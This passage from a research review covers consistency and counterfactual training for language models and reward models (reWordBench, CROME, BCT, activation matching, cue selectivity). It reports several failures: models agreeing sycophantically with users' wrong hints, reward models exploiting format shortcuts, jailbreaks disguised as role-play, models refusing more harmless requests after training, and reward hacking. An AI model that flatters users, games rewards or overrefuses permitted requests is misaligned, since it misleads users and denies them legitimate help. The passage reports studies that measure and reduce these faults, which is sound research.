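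*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score. The edits should leave the ranking unchanged, but ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, often falling below the 50% expected from guessing.

Most of the edits reword, misspell or pad the text, but one tests a shortcut. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%. A model that used only the format would have dropped to near zero, so these reward models also relied on the mathematics, but part of their original accuracy came from the format.

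To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues had a Llama model paraphrase each training answer *y* as *ỹ*, then minimised

(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + *α*(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, *ỹ*))².

*R* is the reward model's score for an answer to prompt *x*, and *s* is the score in the training data. The second term is a consistency loss, with *α* set to 10. In a comparison experiment, training on the paraphrases as ordinary extra examples with the same score *s* helped less in every category.

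| RewardBench category | Ordinary training: original → edited | Consistency loss: original → edited | Loss on kinds of edit not used in training, ordinary / consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | 15.9 / 8.3 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 17.1 / 8.9 points |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 9.1 / 5.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | 21.9 / 16.6 points |

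Training on paraphrases alone roughly halved the accuracy lost to other edits in the two chat categories, which is better transfer than most of the synonym-trained classifiers showed. However, part of this improvement came from lower accuracy on the original answers. In Chat Hard, the gap between original and edited answers shrank by about eight points, but accuracy on edited answers rose by less than four. In Safety, accuracy fell on both, so the reward model became more stable but less accurate. The gap shrank least, in proportion, in Reasoning, the category that contains the swapped formats. A paraphrase usually changes wording and leaves any box in place, so there is little reason to expect paraphrase training to stop the model from relying on format.

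The gains carried over to a policy. Wu and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt, selected the best with each reward model, and fine-tuned a language model on the selected answers. A Llama model used as a judge preferred the policy based on the consistency-trained reward model more often than the one based on the ordinary reward model. It also more often preferred the consistency-trained model's selections when the selected answers were compared directly. Win rates were up to 59%, and controlling for length did not change the outcome. However, the same Llama model had written the paraphrases, so a shared stylistic bias may account for some of the advantage.

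### Pairs that change the quality of an answer

Paraphrases teach a reward model which differences between answers to ignore, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds pairs that teach it which ones matter. In its method, CROME, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. As with label-changing pairs, the writer of these pairs doesn't have to name the shortcuts.

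Improving an answer often changes its style as well. A clearer explanation may also be longer, so the pair could reinforce a preference for length. CROME therefore reuses pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If two explanations of how vaccines work appear under a question about tax law, neither is any use, and the longer one should not score higher. For a difference *Δ* between the two scores, the loss on a tied pair is

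−½[log *σ*(*Δ*) + log *σ*(−*Δ*)],

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models from three language models, in two versions each, and compared CROME with an earlier data-augmentation method called RRM. CROME had the higher RewardBench average in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Its best model, which used Gemma-2-9B, scored 87.8%, against 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. The gains were largest in Safety and Reasoning. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell in five of the six comparisons and on Chat Hard in three.

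Some of the improvement probably came from the model that generated the pairs. CROME led RRM by 5.3 points on Gemma-2-9B when Gemini 2.0 Flash generated them, but by only 2.6 when the open Gemma-3-27B did. The method still works with a weaker model, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasise, but the smaller lead suggests that the quality of the edits matters a great deal.

CROME also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 edits from reWordBench, none of which it had trained on. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8% in relative terms when the answers were edited, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%.

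The tied pairs might themselves introduce a shortcut. A reward model could learn to disregard length only when an answer is off topic, much as the reading-comprehension model learned to disregard only the last sentence. Results with different kinds of tied pairs are consistent with this. Tied pairs placed under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average, but the best reWordBench results came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. Both answers in those pairs were on topic. Every version with tied pairs did better than quality-changing pairs alone.

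Srivastava and colleagues tested CROME's practical value by using it to select answers, not to train a policy. They expected its advantage over RRM to grow with the number of candidates, because rare shortcuts are more likely to appear in a larger set. GPT-4 rated CROME's choice above RRM's in 28% of cases with four candidates and 45% with 32, while RRM's share rose from 14% to 22% and ties became rarer. Excluding ties, CROME's win rate was 66% with four candidates and 67% with 32, so its advantage hardly grew.

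### Training a model to disregard a user's hint

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. To train against it, researchers pair a question with a copy that contains a hint, such as "I believe the answer is B". In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question without the hint, then fine-tuned it to write the same reasoning and answer when the hint was present. This method, BCT, needs no answer key, because the training target is the model's own response to the question without the hint. The hints pointed to random options, so they were sometimes right.

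Chua and colleagues trained a model with suggested answers as the only cue, then tested it on new tasks with eight other cues. The figures show, in percentage points, how much more often the model gave the cued wrong answer with the cue than without it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, they show how often the model changed its answer. The control model was trained on its own answers to questions without cues.

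| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square beside the answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Wrong answer already placed in the conversation | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Misleading pattern in examples of bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
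| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Training on one kind of hint reduced sensitivity to other kinds by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control. The clearest shortcut among these was a black square, which marked the correct answer in every earlier example and a wrong answer in the final question. Its effect fell by more than half, even though the training data contained no squares. BCT barely reduced the effect of a wrong argument, and it did not reduce the effect of the order of options, where there is no added text to ignore.

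Varied wording helped the training transfer. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the hint and placed it at different points in the prompt. When they used only one version of the hint, the average reduction on other cues fell from 37% to 20%. Varying the position and content of distractor sentences had a similar benefit in reading comprehension.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared BCT with a method that matches the model's internal activations, instead of its answers, between the hinted and clean prompts. This method minimises the squared distance between the two sets of activations over the text that follows the hint. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally in models from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

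Irpan and colleagues also used the methods against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in role-play or other disguises. BCT cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. They warn that models trained this way might learn to ignore too much, the same problem that antonym attacks exposed in classifiers.

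Copying fixed answers can also damage other abilities. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model in training answer the hinted question *x̃* and have a frozen copy of the original model score each word as if it had seen only the clean question *x*. For word *y*ₜ, the training signal is

log *π*(*y*ₜ | earlier words, *x̃*) − log *π*₀(*y*ₜ | earlier words, *x*),

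where *π* is the model in training and *π*₀ the frozen copy. If the hint raises the probability of "C" from 0.2 to 0.8, writing "C" costs log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so training makes it less likely. Averaged over three models, the rate of agreement with a user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for copying fixed answers. Copying also cost as much as 28 points on a mathematics test, a loss that the new method largely avoided. The test questions were new, but the hints had the same format as in training, so the sycophancy result doesn't show transfer to other cues.

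### When the hint is right

Most of these tests used only wrong hints, which makes ignoring every hint look ideal. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also used correct hints in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods: BCT, the activation method, one that matches attention patterns, and one that uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it.

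All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong hint, but correct hints lost about as much influence. The models had learned to give hints less weight without learning to tell correct hints from wrong ones. On questions that a model got wrong without help, the drop for correct hints differed from the drop for wrong ones by between −2 and +7 percentage points.

This outcome is unsurprising because the hint was right on only 239 of the 1,213 training questions (20%), about as often as a random guess among five options. Ignoring the hint is a good rule in that environment. If the users were experts who were right 90% of the time, the same rule would discard useful evidence. It would still be environment-independent, since it works equally well whoever is asking, but it would be less accurate than a rule that considered the user's reliability. Unlike a letterhead or a black square, a user's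 opinion is therefore sometimes a reason to prefer an answer.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by using the correct labels to choose its targets, but training still reduced the influence of correct and wrong hints by similar amounts. They point to more promising work by another team, which used reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the hint was right or wrong. Those models kept their performance when the hint was right.

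The effect of training also depended on where the hint appeared. Gupta and colleagues always put the hint before the question during training. When the test hint was also there, every method removed at least 80% of the tendency to follow wrong hints. When it came after the answer options, the activation and attention methods removed only 14% to 28%. Training BCT with hints in four positions extended its effect to hints at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the effect on hints at the start.

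Transfer to five other cues was weaker than transfer to new questions, and on Llama, BCT hardly changed responses to those cues. Chua and colleagues had found more transfer, but they used about 10,000 training pairs, varied positions and written reasoning, whereas Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter. The reinforcement-learning method transferred best, partly because on Gemma it produced a model that chose option D on 54% of questions without any hint. A model with this bias can appear to resist hints towards A, B and C.

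Gupta and colleagues found that a few attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, still carried the hint to the answer after training, though less strongly. Resetting those heads to their values for the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, whereas resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

Consistency training can also reinforce a fault. If a model already agrees with users on clean prompts, its own answers are a bad training target. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods that reliably reduced reward hacking also increased sycophancy. The increase was largest in base models and almost absent in instruction-tuned ones. Irpan and colleagues avoided a similar problem with jailbreaks by training only on requests that the model already refused when undisguised.

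### Whether larger models still need the training

There is little evidence so far that larger models are less prone to these weaknesses. Wu and colleagues tested reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and performance fell by similar amounts in the larger and smaller ones. Irpan and colleagues cite earlier findings that sycophancy increases with both model size and instruction tuning. Reasoning before answering doesn't eliminate sycophancy either. The three models in Han and colleagues' sycophancy experiment all do this, but before training they adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time.

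Training may affect a model's robustness to text edits more than size does. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen-3-8B lost 2.8% of its accuracy when the text was edited, while Olmo-3-7B lost 26.9%. The two models are nearly the same size, but the tasks selected for each may explain part of the gap. The benefit of better pairs persisted in larger reward models. CROME led RRM by 4.5 and 5.5 points for the two versions based on Gemma-2-2B, and by 5.3 and 2.0 points for those based on Gemma-2-9B.

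These experiments did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than a 70-billion-parameter reward model from 2024 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The closest result for a current model comes from the noun-deletion test of Grok 4.7 described earlier, in which no cue conflicted with the evidence.
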